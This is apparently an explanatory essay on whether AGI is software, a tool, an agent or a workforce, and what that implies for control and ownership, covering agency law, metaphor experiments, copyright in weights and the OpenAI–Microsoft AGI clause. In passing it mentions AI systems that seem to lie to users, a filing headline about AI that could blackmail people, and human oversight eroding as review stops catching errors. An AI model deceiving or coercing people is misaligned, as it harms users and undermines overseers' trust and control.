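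*AGI isn't just a technology* treats agency as a matter of degree, which may be the better approach. A chess program takes steps towards a goal, but only on a chessboard, while people make long-range plans that contain many smaller goals. GPT-6 Astra, which can work alone for hours but not dependably, falls somewhere in between. A buyer would learn more from asking how long a system can run without review, and what it can spend or delete in that time, than from asking whether it is an agent.

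### AGI as a workforce

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the danger comes from combining them. A chess program is intelligent but narrow. A chatbot that needs a person to direct each step is general but has little autonomy, and a self-driving car is autonomous within a limited job. A system with all three at the level of a capable person could replace that person entirely. Aguirre wants governments to prevent this by capping computing power and imposing strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on developers who combine all three. He would encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties.

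He also offers refusals as evidence that AI is unlike other technology. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the same work, he observes that ChatGPT will not help someone mix a poison, and says that other software does not disobey explicit requests like this. That claim is too strong, since Adobe Photoshop has long refused to open images of many banknotes. But Photoshop's developers wrote a rule to block banknotes, whereas a model applies what it learned in training to requests that nobody foresaw, so its owner can't list in advance everything it will refuse.

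Aguirre expects people to give up control gradually. A chief executive whose rivals use AI advisers will feel obliged to use one too, and the advice will be good again and again, until the executive's job is mainly to click "yes". Drexler thinks the incentive to surrender strategic decisions is weak. They disagree partly about whether checking will remain worth the trouble. Suppose an error costs the insurer $L$, the system makes one with probability $p$, and a reviewer who costs $c$ catches a fraction $q$ of them. Checking pays if

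$$p\,q\,L > c$$

If a wrong decision costs $500 and a $10 review catches 80% of errors, checking pays only while the error rate is above 2.5%. A routine claims department would therefore stop checking most decisions once the system became reliable enough. For a decision that could ruin the company, the loss $L$ is so large that checking pays even at a tiny error rate, which supports Drexler. But if the reviewer cannot follow the system's reasoning, the share of errors caught, $q$, will be close to zero, and review will accomplish little even when catching an error would be very valuable.

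Dario Amodei of Anthropic presents the industry's goal in terms that hardly fit a product. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each genius would be an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to use a computer as a remote employee does. It would take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and ask for clarification when needed. Its owner could run millions of copies, working independently or together.

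Andreessen now uses similar language. On Joe Rogan's podcast in May 2026, he imagined a programmer in charge of "an org chart of bots" numbering in the thousands, and said that a bot never gets sick and "never files HR complaints". A software developer quoted in Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* describes the same future from the workers' side, pointing out that agents won't unionise and can't strike. Andreessen can consistently think that the bots are owned code and that they will do the work of employees, but calling them owned code leaves out most of what matters about the second claim.

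People argue about who may have a copy of a software product and on what terms. If the product is a workforce, they also have to ask who gives the orders, whose orders prevail when two bosses disagree, and what the workers should refuse to do. Suppose the insurer's managers decide to reject valid claims and hope that customers give up. They would need hundreds of human clerks to go along with this, and some might resign, tell a journalist or write to the regulator. A few managers could do it with an AI workforce by changing an instruction, unless the model refused. A refusal would give customers some protection, but that protection would depend on how the developer had trained the model. The developer would therefore have a power over the insurer's daily operations that the supplier of a payroll program doesn't have.

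A developer that supplies a general, autonomous system resembles a temporary staffing agency. The agency selects and trains the workers, its client directs them, and each can blame the other when something goes wrong. But the agency's workers have separate judgement, so one may notice what another missed, while copies of one model tend to share their mistakes. The workers are also people with legal rights, whereas current law gives AI systems neither wages nor personhood. The comparison therefore helps show how much a single instruction could accomplish, but it is much less useful for deciding what anyone owes the system.

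Classifying a system as an agent rather than a tool also suggests different policies. Representative Ro Khanna responded to Andreessen's remarks by proposing to "tax agentic AI more than workers", according to Common Dreams. Nobody proposes such a tax on word processors, although they replaced many typists.

### Normal technology that isn't a product

Someone can reject the idea of AI as a country of geniuses without thinking of it as a software product. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They oppose treating AI as something like a separate species, but their examples of normal technology are electricity and the internet, which they call transformative. Electricity changed almost every industry, yet nobody buys it under a software licence, and its suppliers often have to serve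 all customers at regulated prices. Calling AI "normal" is therefore a claim about how it will affect society, and doesn't imply any particular owner or seller.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* think it underestimates how different AI may be. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment. In an interview that Prospect sets against Narayanan and Kapoor's work, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the forecast *AI 2027*, pointed to cases in which AI systems seem to lie to their users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow-moving institutions to delay the effects of AI. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals such as doctors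 were already using chatbots for serious work without waiting for their institutions.

In a November 2025 essay written with several of the *AI 2027* writers, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. Their position is therefore a forecast about how AI is likely to develop and spread, rather than a claim that every possible AI system must behave like electricity. Fast enough progress could prove the forecast wrong.

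A year later they kept the forecast but changed the emphasis. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts views by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. People who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle share one corner with some of the industry's fiercest critics. People who would protect existing professions and institutions from change are in another. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years, so they want people to ask how testing could become faster and remain safe.

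They also think that AI research agents do much better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This is evidence against the idea that a workforce of geniuses had already arrived. However, the paper reporting it dates from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra was released, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

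Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they have less confidence than Aguirre does in restricting access to them. In the insurer's case, this would mean worrying less about who may run the model and more about whether customers can appeal to a person and whether an auditor can find a pattern of wrongful rejections. These protections would be useful whether clerks, a conventional program or a thousand agents handled the claims.

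### What agency law can and cannot lend

Lawyers use "agent" in a narrower sense than engineers do. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, agency arises when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty and care. An AI system can book a flight for someone, but current law does not recognise it as a person who can consent or owe duties. The *Restatement* therefore describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

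The law professor Noam Kolt nevertheless finds the comparison useful. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025) he applies both agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents to AI. An estate agent knows more about the market than the homeowner who hires them, and might prefer a quick sale to a good one. The usual remedies are to pay a commission, monitor the work and sue for misconduct. Kolt argues that these may work poorly on AI agents, which may make decisions that people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale they cannot follow. He uses the theory mainly to show which problems of delegation remain with AI agents and which remedies no longer fit. His analysis does not require AI systems to have legal rights or duties.

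Others worry that calling a system an agent will help people avoid responsibility for what it does. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that describing robots as persons leads to bad decisions about who is responsible. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about a discounted fare, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger.

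But agency law does not normally let the principal escape liability. An employer is usually liable for what employees do in the course of their work, and a company can be bound by a clerk who exceeds an internal limit if the company led customers to believe the clerk had the authority. If the insurer's AI system offers a customer $50,000 when its internal limit is $5,000, a court could hold the insurer to the offer by treating the system as either a clerk with apparent authority or the insurer's own instrument. The insurer could blame the system only if it counted as an independent party acting for no one, which neither approach requires.

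The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly all American states have adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Its official commentary also describes the electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. The act allows such programs to form contracts even when nobody knows about the particular deal, and the commentary says that the person using the program is generally responsible for the results.

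## How the words used for AI affect judgments about who should control it

The law can treat one program as both an agent and a tool, but people who argue about AGI usually pick one word and draw conclusions about control from it. The argument tends to have three steps:

1. AGI is a kind of X.
2. Y controls things of kind X.
3. So Y should control AGI.

The company that makes a piece of software controls it and licenses it to others. A public regulator has much of the control over a utility such as electricity. Governments decide who may have most weapons, and employers direct their employees within the limits of employment law. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the insurer's office system and still disagree about whether the government may take it away, because one calls it software and the other a weapon.

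The second step is about what happens now and the third is about what ought to happen, so people who move from the second to the third have to assume that the reasons for the present arrangement also apply to AGI.

### How the argument can fail

AGI may lack the feature that justified the rule. Regulators control the price of piped water because a second set of pipes under every street would be a waste of money, which leaves customers with one supplier. In economic terms, one firm can supply the quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$ more cheaply than two firms could:

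$$C(q_1 + q_2) < C(q_1) + C(q_2)$$

Several companies now sell AI systems of similar ability, so an insurer that dislikes one supplier's terms can try another. If training became so expensive that only one company could afford it, the argument for treating AI as a utility would be much stronger, even though the models would be the same kind of thing.

The argument from employment is incomplete for a different reason. An employer may direct an employee largely because the employee agreed to this in return for wages and can leave. An AI system hasn't agreed to anything, so there must be another reason for the insurer to direct it like a clerk, perhaps that the insurer will have to pay for its mistakes.

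People mostly let the buyer and seller of ordinary software settle the terms because those two bear most of the consequences. When a system decides insurance claims, the consequences also fall on claimants, who signed neither the licence nor the usage policy. The justification for weapons rules is different, because the main use of a weapon is to hurt people. A model that can help with a cyberattack is partly like a weapon, but the insurer wants the same model for paperwork.

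Even if the comparison is good, the argument can also fail because the rule comes from a statute that does not cover AGI. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot company might get some of this protection if a court treated the chatbot like a search engine, but probably not if it decided that the company had helped to create the answers. The court would have to apply the statute's term, "information content provider", regardless of what the public calls a chatbot.

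The Outer Space Treaty had a similar gap. It forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could carry them through space without technically completing an orbit. Most people would have called this a space weapon, but the treaty still did not cover it. Lawmakers can close such a gap by rewording the law, but rewording cannot make a utility rule sensible for AI if the market has plenty of suppliers.

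### Maas's collection of AI metaphors

Both legal examples come from Matthijs Maas (2023). His *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 analogies from expert, political and public debate, and groups them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. It also lists the policy questions each analogy raises. For example, calling AI a weapon raises questions about its spread and the laws of war, and calling it a substitute for labour raises questions about retraining and compensation.

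Maas's entry for software covers cloud computing, open-source development and bugs. A separate entry, which includes "AI as a product", covers purchasing procedures and product-safety rules. Neither includes a maker's right to decide who uses the system. This helps correct the three-step argument, because programmers give away a great deal of software under licences that let anyone run and change it. Classifying AGI as software therefore doesn't settle whether its maker should control who uses it, as with Photoshop, or whether anyone should be free to run and change it, as with Linux.

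Maas's best example of how a metaphor can affect views on control is data. People who call data the new oil tend to think it belongs to whoever extracts it. Those who compare it to sunlight want everyone to share it, and those who call it a public utility want public investment and new institutions to look after it. If data is a kind of labour, the people who generate it have a claim to own it.

It is harder to tell how much the metaphors themselves changed policy. For instance, the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict like land or sea, and Maas links this description to the creation of US Cyber Command. But a military facing attacks on its computers would have had good reasons to set up such a command whatever it called the internet. Maas calls his survey non-exhaustive and does not describe a search method, so it shows the variety of AI metaphors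 but not how common each one is.

Research on AI metaphors has grown quickly since then, with dozens of papers in 2025, according to the blog Making Science Public (2025). But to find out whether a word changes people's judgments, researchers have to give different words to similar groups of people and compare their answers.

### Experiments on names for AI systems

The experiments closest to the question predate ChatGPT. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) first showed 397 people, mostly British, one of ten terms each, with no description of any system. The participants then rated statements such as "is controllable by humans" from 1 to 5. "Computer program" averaged 3.91 for controllability and "artificial intelligence" 3.52, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. Participants also rated "computer program" as less human-like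 than "artificial intelligence" (1.76 against 2.39). But the term did not significantly affect how well they expected the system to do compared with a person at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

In the second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In one story a system assigned him a machine part to check, and in the other it judged his phone calls with customers. The researchers gave the system one of six names, or replaced it with a human manager, and asked people to rate fairness and trust from 1 to 7. They found no significant difference between "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" on either rating. People trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" more than the other systems to judge the calls, but less than the others to assign the maintenance work.

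The system's task affected trust much more than its name did. Average trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.48 when it judged Chris's calls and 4.94 when it assigned his maintenance work. Changing its name to "computer program" raised trust by less than 0.4 in either story. Langer and colleagues suspect that names have the most influence when people know little else about a system, as their participants did. An insurer that had tried a system for a month would know more.

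An earlier study, *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, Burns and colleagues, 2020), tested only the labels by having 59 people rate 25 technology terms. On a scale from −4 (bad) to 4 (good), "a software program" scored 1.46 and "a bot" −0.38, although a company could use either name for the same chat service. The raters also thought that autonomous or intelligent technologies acted on their own, or seemed to act intentionally, more often than traditional ones did. This held after the researchers removed the three terms containing "automated" or "autonomous". These results are evidence of what the words suggest to people, who may well have pictured a different machine for each word.

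Researchers began studying human-like descriptions of AI more recently. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) examines how such descriptions of AI products affect trust, and reports no known earlier study of them. "Human-like" can mean several things. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, separates autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to feel. Stories about AI often combine the two. An agent that does office work may suggest autonomy, and a companion that responds to emotions may suggest sentience. The distinction matters for arguments about control because someone might want to restrict a system that acts on its own and protect one that can suffer.

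The facts of a case can affect people's judgments more than the general category an AI system is placed in. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), roughly 160 participants judged how far a language model, an "agentic tool" and a human user had each caused a bad outcome. The agentic tool averaged 67.6 for causation, the language model 60.3 and the human 56.9. The three did not differ significantly in blame overall. But the judgments depended heavily on which of two versions of the scenario participants had read. The difference between the three parties accounted for about 5% of the relevant variation in causal judgments (measured by partial eta squared), while the change in that difference between versions accounted for 48%. Participants were comparing separate parties to one event, so the study cannot show what happens when people give one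 system two names.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

None of these experiments asked people to choose a policy. The best-known evidence on policy choices is about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a report on rising crime in the imaginary city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed more policing or punishment, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others mostly wanted to deal with causes such as poverty and poor schools.

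A second experiment, with 253 people online, changed a single word and got a similar result, 71% against 54%. The metaphor had no effect at the end of the report. Merely thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" beforehand had no effect either. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor affects how people take in the information that follows it. Hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced them.

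The earlier experiments had no neutral version, so they could not show which metaphor influenced people, or by how much. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added a version that called crime a "problem". They also tested a version without phrases that might have sustained the metaphor, such as "regain its strength". They found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments, the largest of which had 1,026 participants. In two of the experiments, they asked for people's preferences both before and after reading, and people became more supportive of enforcement whichever word the report used.

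Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the answers, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. In 2011 people rated these programmes as slightly closer to enforcement than to social reform, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled new data with some from the largest of the four experiments. When they counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, the virus metaphor seemed to make people favour enforcement more, the opposite of the original finding. When they counted it as reform, the original effect returned, with 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group choosing enforcement. The finding is not strong evidence, because its direction depends on how that one answer is classified.

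They then ran an experiment without the troublesome answer. Of 521 participants, 61.0% chose street patrols over educational reform after reading about a beast, and 53.4% after reading about a virus. This is a fairer test, and the effect was in the expected direction, but it was small. They reported an effect size of 0.09 on Cohen's $w$, a measure on which 0.1 usually counts as small. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs about

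$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{w^2} = \frac{7.84}{0.0081} \approx 970$$

participants. With 521, the chance is only a little better than even, so some failures to replicate are to be expected even if the effect is real.

In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor could make a bigger difference than political party. But in the 2015 experiment, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the gap between the metaphors. Meta-analyses of other metaphor experiments have also found that metaphors persuade people slightly more than literal wording on average, though results vary a good deal between studies.

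### From "computer program" to control of AGI

None of these experiments tested whether calling AGI "software" changes people's views about who should control it. The closest result is the higher controllability rating for "computer program", which could support opposite policies. Someone who thinks a system is easy to control might be happy to leave it to its maker, or might conclude that the government could regulate it without difficulty. The crime experiments did measure policy views, and they make it plausible that a word could shift opinion about AGI by a few percentage points. But their participants had only a paragraph about a fictional city to go on, whereas many people now use AI at work and have views about the companies that make it.

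The word "software" may also matter less than the argument around it. In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis distinguish metaphors in individual words from those in the underlying concepts, and note that earlier reviews of the experiments mostly covered the words. A chief executive could treat AGI as a software product by talking about customers, licences and new releases, without using the word "software".

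A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe the same capable office system to everyone, randomly assign each person to see it called software, an AI system or a digital workforce, and ask who should decide what happens to it. If the effect were as small as in the last crime experiment, they would need about 970 people for each pair of names. They should also ask separately about access, use and behaviour, because someone could reasonably want the government to decide who may have the system, the insurer using it to decide which claims it handles, and the developer to decide what it refuses to do.

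## Who can own an AGI

Like control, ownership of an AGI can be divided. A developer may own the code outright, protect the weights mainly by keeping them secret, rent the chips the system runs on and have no rights in the answers it produces.

### The parts that can have an owner

The code is the simplest part, because employers normally own the copyright in programs that their staff write at work. The chips often belong to another company. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which means that much of OpenAI's work runs on computers it doesn't own.

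Much of the training data belongs to people other than the developer. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training Anthropic's model Claude on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the case. The authors and publishers kept their copyrights but got no ownership stake in Claude.

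OpenAI's terms of use give customers whatever rights OpenAI has in the output, "if any". There may be none, because in the United States nobody has copyright in a text that a machine wrote without enough human creativity. If the insurer's office system writes brochures unaided, a rival may be free to copy them.

People who buy shares in a developer own part of the company, not the model, and their control may be much smaller than their stake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing for Anthropic's planned share sale that the company's founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special class of share. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board and have no financial stake in the company.

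### Copyright in the weights

Copyright would be the best right to have in the weights, because it binds people who never made an agreement with the developer.

A developer can argue that weights fit the American definition of a computer program given earlier (17 U.S.C. § 101), since the inference code produces nothing useful without them and the definition includes instructions that a computer uses only indirectly. It doesn't matter that people can't read the weights, because in 1983 a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* that copyright covers object code, even when the code is stored in a chip. The opposing argument is that weights are only numbers that the real instructions tell the computer to multiply.

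Copyright protects original works of authorship, so the weights need an author whether they count as a program or as data. If they are not a program, the developer could still have a claim, because a collection of data can also qualify if someone selected or arranged it creatively.

The cost of training an AGI does not strengthen a claim to copyright in it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court denied copyright to an alphabetical telephone directory because a work needs at least a little creativity, however much effort went into it.

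The author must also be human. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him, noting that a copyright's length normally depends on the author's lifespan and that an author's spouse can inherit rights. The court also cited the legal definition of a computer program as a sign that Congress regards machines as tools. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The ruling does not prevent people from holding copyright in work they make with AI. It also does not settle who, if anyone, is the author of a model's weights, because a developer would name its engineers as authors rather than the training program.

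The engineers could compare themselves to a photographer. In 1884 the Supreme Court accepted that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though the camera made the image, because he had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. Engineers choose the architecture, assemble the data and write examples of good answers.

The comparison with photography is weak on control, because a photographer can see the scene before taking the picture, while no engineer can predict what a given weight will be. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally do not give people enough control over an AI system's output to make them its authors, and a court could easily say the same of training choices. Training also differs from compiling. Object code carries over what the programmer wrote, whereas the expression most likely to survive in the weights belongs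 to the people who wrote the training text. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. In the same month the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it.

The developer also has to deal with the rule that copyright does not cover processes or methods of operation. Another federal appeals court held in 2004, in *Southco v. Kanebridge*, that a manufacturer had no copyright in part numbers that its own numbering rules dictated. The rule in training is to reduce the error, which looks similar. A developer could reply that the error does not dictate any particular set of weights. If a layer of the network has $n$ interchangeable neurons, engineers can put them in

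$$n!$$

different orders, moving their connections with them, without changing the model's answers. Ten neurons already allow 3,628,800 orders. This is a good reply to the claim that function leaves no choice, but a random starting point usually makes the choice, and randomness isn't authorship.

The case against copyright therefore looks stronger, at least for weights that come straight from training on a large body of text. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* also concludes that weights are largely outside copyright. Calling the weights software would not change this, but legislation could. In 1988, for example, the British Parliament provided that the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation.

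### What the owner has left after a leak

Trade secret law suits weights better than copyright does because it doesn't require an author. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the information must be valuable because other people don't generally know it, and the owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights behind a hosted service can easily meet both conditions. But the act allows anyone to develop the same thing independently. A rival could also train its own model on the first model's answers, a practice called distillation. The developer's contract may forbid this, but it is harder to call the answers secret when the developer sells them to anyone.

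Suppose the developer lets the insurer run the model on its own computers, and an employee posts the weights online. The developer can sue the insurer for breach of contract if the insurer promised to protect the weights. It can also sue the employee, who probably couldn't pay for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The contract doesn't bind a competing insurer that downloads the weights, because the competitor never signed it. Trade secret law may still apply if the competitor knew, or had reason to know, that the weights were stolen.

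That protection weakens as the file spreads. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against a man who had posted code for unlocking DVDs, because so many people had copied the code that it was probably no longer secret. Copyright would survive the same leak, and the developer could use it against each new copy.

Meta had a leak of this kind in 2023, when someone publicly posted the weights of its first LLaMA model about a week after Meta gave them to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown notices under copyright law, but people kept sharing the weights. Anthropic has warned investors that state-sponsored hackers or its own staff might gain unauthorised access to its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If the weights have no copyright, security protects their owner better than legal action does.

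### The AGI provisions between OpenAI and Microsoft

A contract can also make rights depend on what a system is called, as OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft did for almost seven years. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product would have meant changing its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI excluded AGI from the deal because it wanted to spread AGI's benefits widely, not because it thought AGI was something other than a tool. The announcement compared AGI to a tool that combined the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would not license even pre-AGI technology if doing so conflicted with its mission.

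By late 2023 OpenAI had stated on its website that the board of its nonprofit parent, then six people, would determine when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not apply to AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but he saw no legal obstacle. He foresaw a possible "big dispute" between Microsoft's interest in profit and the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI owned the technology either way, but a board decision that it was AGI would have removed Microsoft's right to use it.

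The profit test came with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, according to The Decoder. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits due to investors, a level called "sufficient AGI". Microsoft's share of those profits was $92 billion at the time. The board could make this finding before the AI had earned the profits, but Microsoft had to approve the method for calculating whether it could. The agreement also reportedly barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030.

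In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its business, and Microsoft wanted to get rid of the clause. Futurism reports that some Microsoft executives had always thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable". People at OpenAI had reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the release of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, preferred a much harder test, 10% annual growth in the world economy.

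OpenAI and Microsoft announced a compromise on October 28, 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI. Verification would no longer cut Microsoft off from the technology, but it would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to model weights, architecture and inference code, which the agreement treated separately from these methods. The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself or with others.

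A lot of money still depended on the panel. If OpenAI earned $40 billion a year in revenue and paid Microsoft the 20% share that The Decoder reports, verification one year earlier would save it $8 billion. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the companies for not disclosing who would sit on the panel or which criteria it would apply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also found the definition unclear.

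On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. On April 27, they signed the current terms, which made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, subject to a cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft (2026). Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

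When GPT-6 Astra came out that September, Brockman called it the beginning of the AGI era, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The old terms required a decision by the board, and later by the panel as well, so his remark would not have met them. Under the new terms, even a formal declaration would not have reduced Microsoft's rights.

In this case the classification decided who could use the technology, because the parties had written it into their contract. They did not have to settle whether AGI was software. Because the profit test did not measure capability, ordinary software such as a payroll program could have passed if it was profitable enough, and a highly capable system would have failed if nobody wanted to pay for it.

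### Whether the public is already a part-owner

Some people think the public already owns part of every large model, although it was not a party to any of these contracts. Models learn from text that millions of people wrote. Universities developed many of the methods with public grants, and the internet, which supplied much of the text, grew out of a Pentagon project. On this view, the companies added only the final step to work that the public had produced or paid for, and took all the profit.

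Dividing the profit by contribution shows how small most individual claims would be. Suppose a model trained on 15 trillion tokens earns $10 billion a year. A writer whose million published words make up about 1.3 million of those tokens would be due

$$\frac{1.3 \times 10^{6}}{1.5 \times 10^{13}} \times \$10^{10} \approx \$870$$

a year if the whole profit went to the writers. Someone who had posted a few restaurant reviews would get a fraction of a cent to perhaps a few dollars. The public's claim therefore makes more sense as a collective one.

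The strongest reply is that supplying something useful to a maker does not give the supplier title to the product. A novelist who learned to write in a public library owes it no part of her royalties. Anyone may use common knowledge, including for profit, and writers who kept their copyrights can sue, as those whose books were pirated did. Even direct public funding doesn't normally make the government a part-owner. Under the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can keep the patents on inventions they make with federal grants, while the government gets a free licence to use the inventions and can, in limited circumstances, require the patent holders to license them to others. Congress could have asked for more, and still can when it funds new research.

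The reply is a good argument against public ownership, but the novelist does not compete with every author in the library at once. If a model takes work away from the people whose writing trained it, that is a reason to tax its profits or attach conditions to public support, neither of which depends on the public owning the model.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes such a bargain. Companies that benefit from public computing power, datasets or research grants would give something back, such as cheap computing for universities, access for public-interest researchers or money for retraining workers. The state could also hold shares in the companies, though Kalash would keep those holdings passive. The parties to this bargain are easier to identify than the owners of the common inheritance. The training text came from all over the world, so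 an American fund that paid only Americans would leave out many of the people who wrote it.

The public has a more specific claim on OpenAI, because its founders set it up as a charity in 2015, and American law requires a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose. After the 2025 restructuring, the charity held about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%. Elon Musk, one of the founders, accused OpenAI's leaders of "stealing the charity". In May 2026 a jury sided with OpenAI after about two hours, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The defence had argued that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit subsidiary and sued too late, so we can learn little from the verdict about what the public is owed.

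### Whether a system with moral standing could be property

All of these claims assume that the model is something people can own. If it had interests that mattered for their own sake, it would have moral status, and people could object to the developer's ownership on moral grounds. Moral status is separate from legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. An insurance company has no feelings, but it can own a building and sue its tenants because it is a legal person. An elephant is not a legal person, even though it has feelings. In 2022 New York's highest court refused by five votes to two to order the release of Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, because the remedy her lawyers sought is for human beings.

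Moral status does not always rule out ownership. A farmer owns his cattle, although cruelty laws limit what he may do to them. Owning a human being is wrong even if the owner is kind, because people have a claim to direct their own lives. An AI system that could suffer but had no lasting plans might need protections similar to cruelty laws. The case against ownership would be much stronger for a system that also cared about its own future.

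It is also unclear what would have the moral status. A company might run 10,000 copies of a model at once from a single file of weights. The file does nothing when it isn't running, so the moral status might belong to each running copy, or to the character they all share. The company could then own the file and still have obligations to the copies it runs.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, leaves Claude's moral status open. Contributors to Lawfare point out that Anthropic wrote it for the public as well as for Claude. Anthropic compares Claude to an employee in some respects, but acknowledges that Claude is not paid and cannot quit or give consent in the way a person can. The company apologises for any needless harm it is doing to Claude if Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally. It has also promised to keep the weights of the models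 it deploys for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. An owner can make such a promise without giving up ownership, and Claude cannot legally enforce it.

According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 filing that if people widely accepted that AI systems were sentient, regulation or public pressure could restrict its operations. The company does not claim that Claude is conscious, but it lists accusations of "digital slavery" as a commercial risk.

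### Rights for AI systems without moral status

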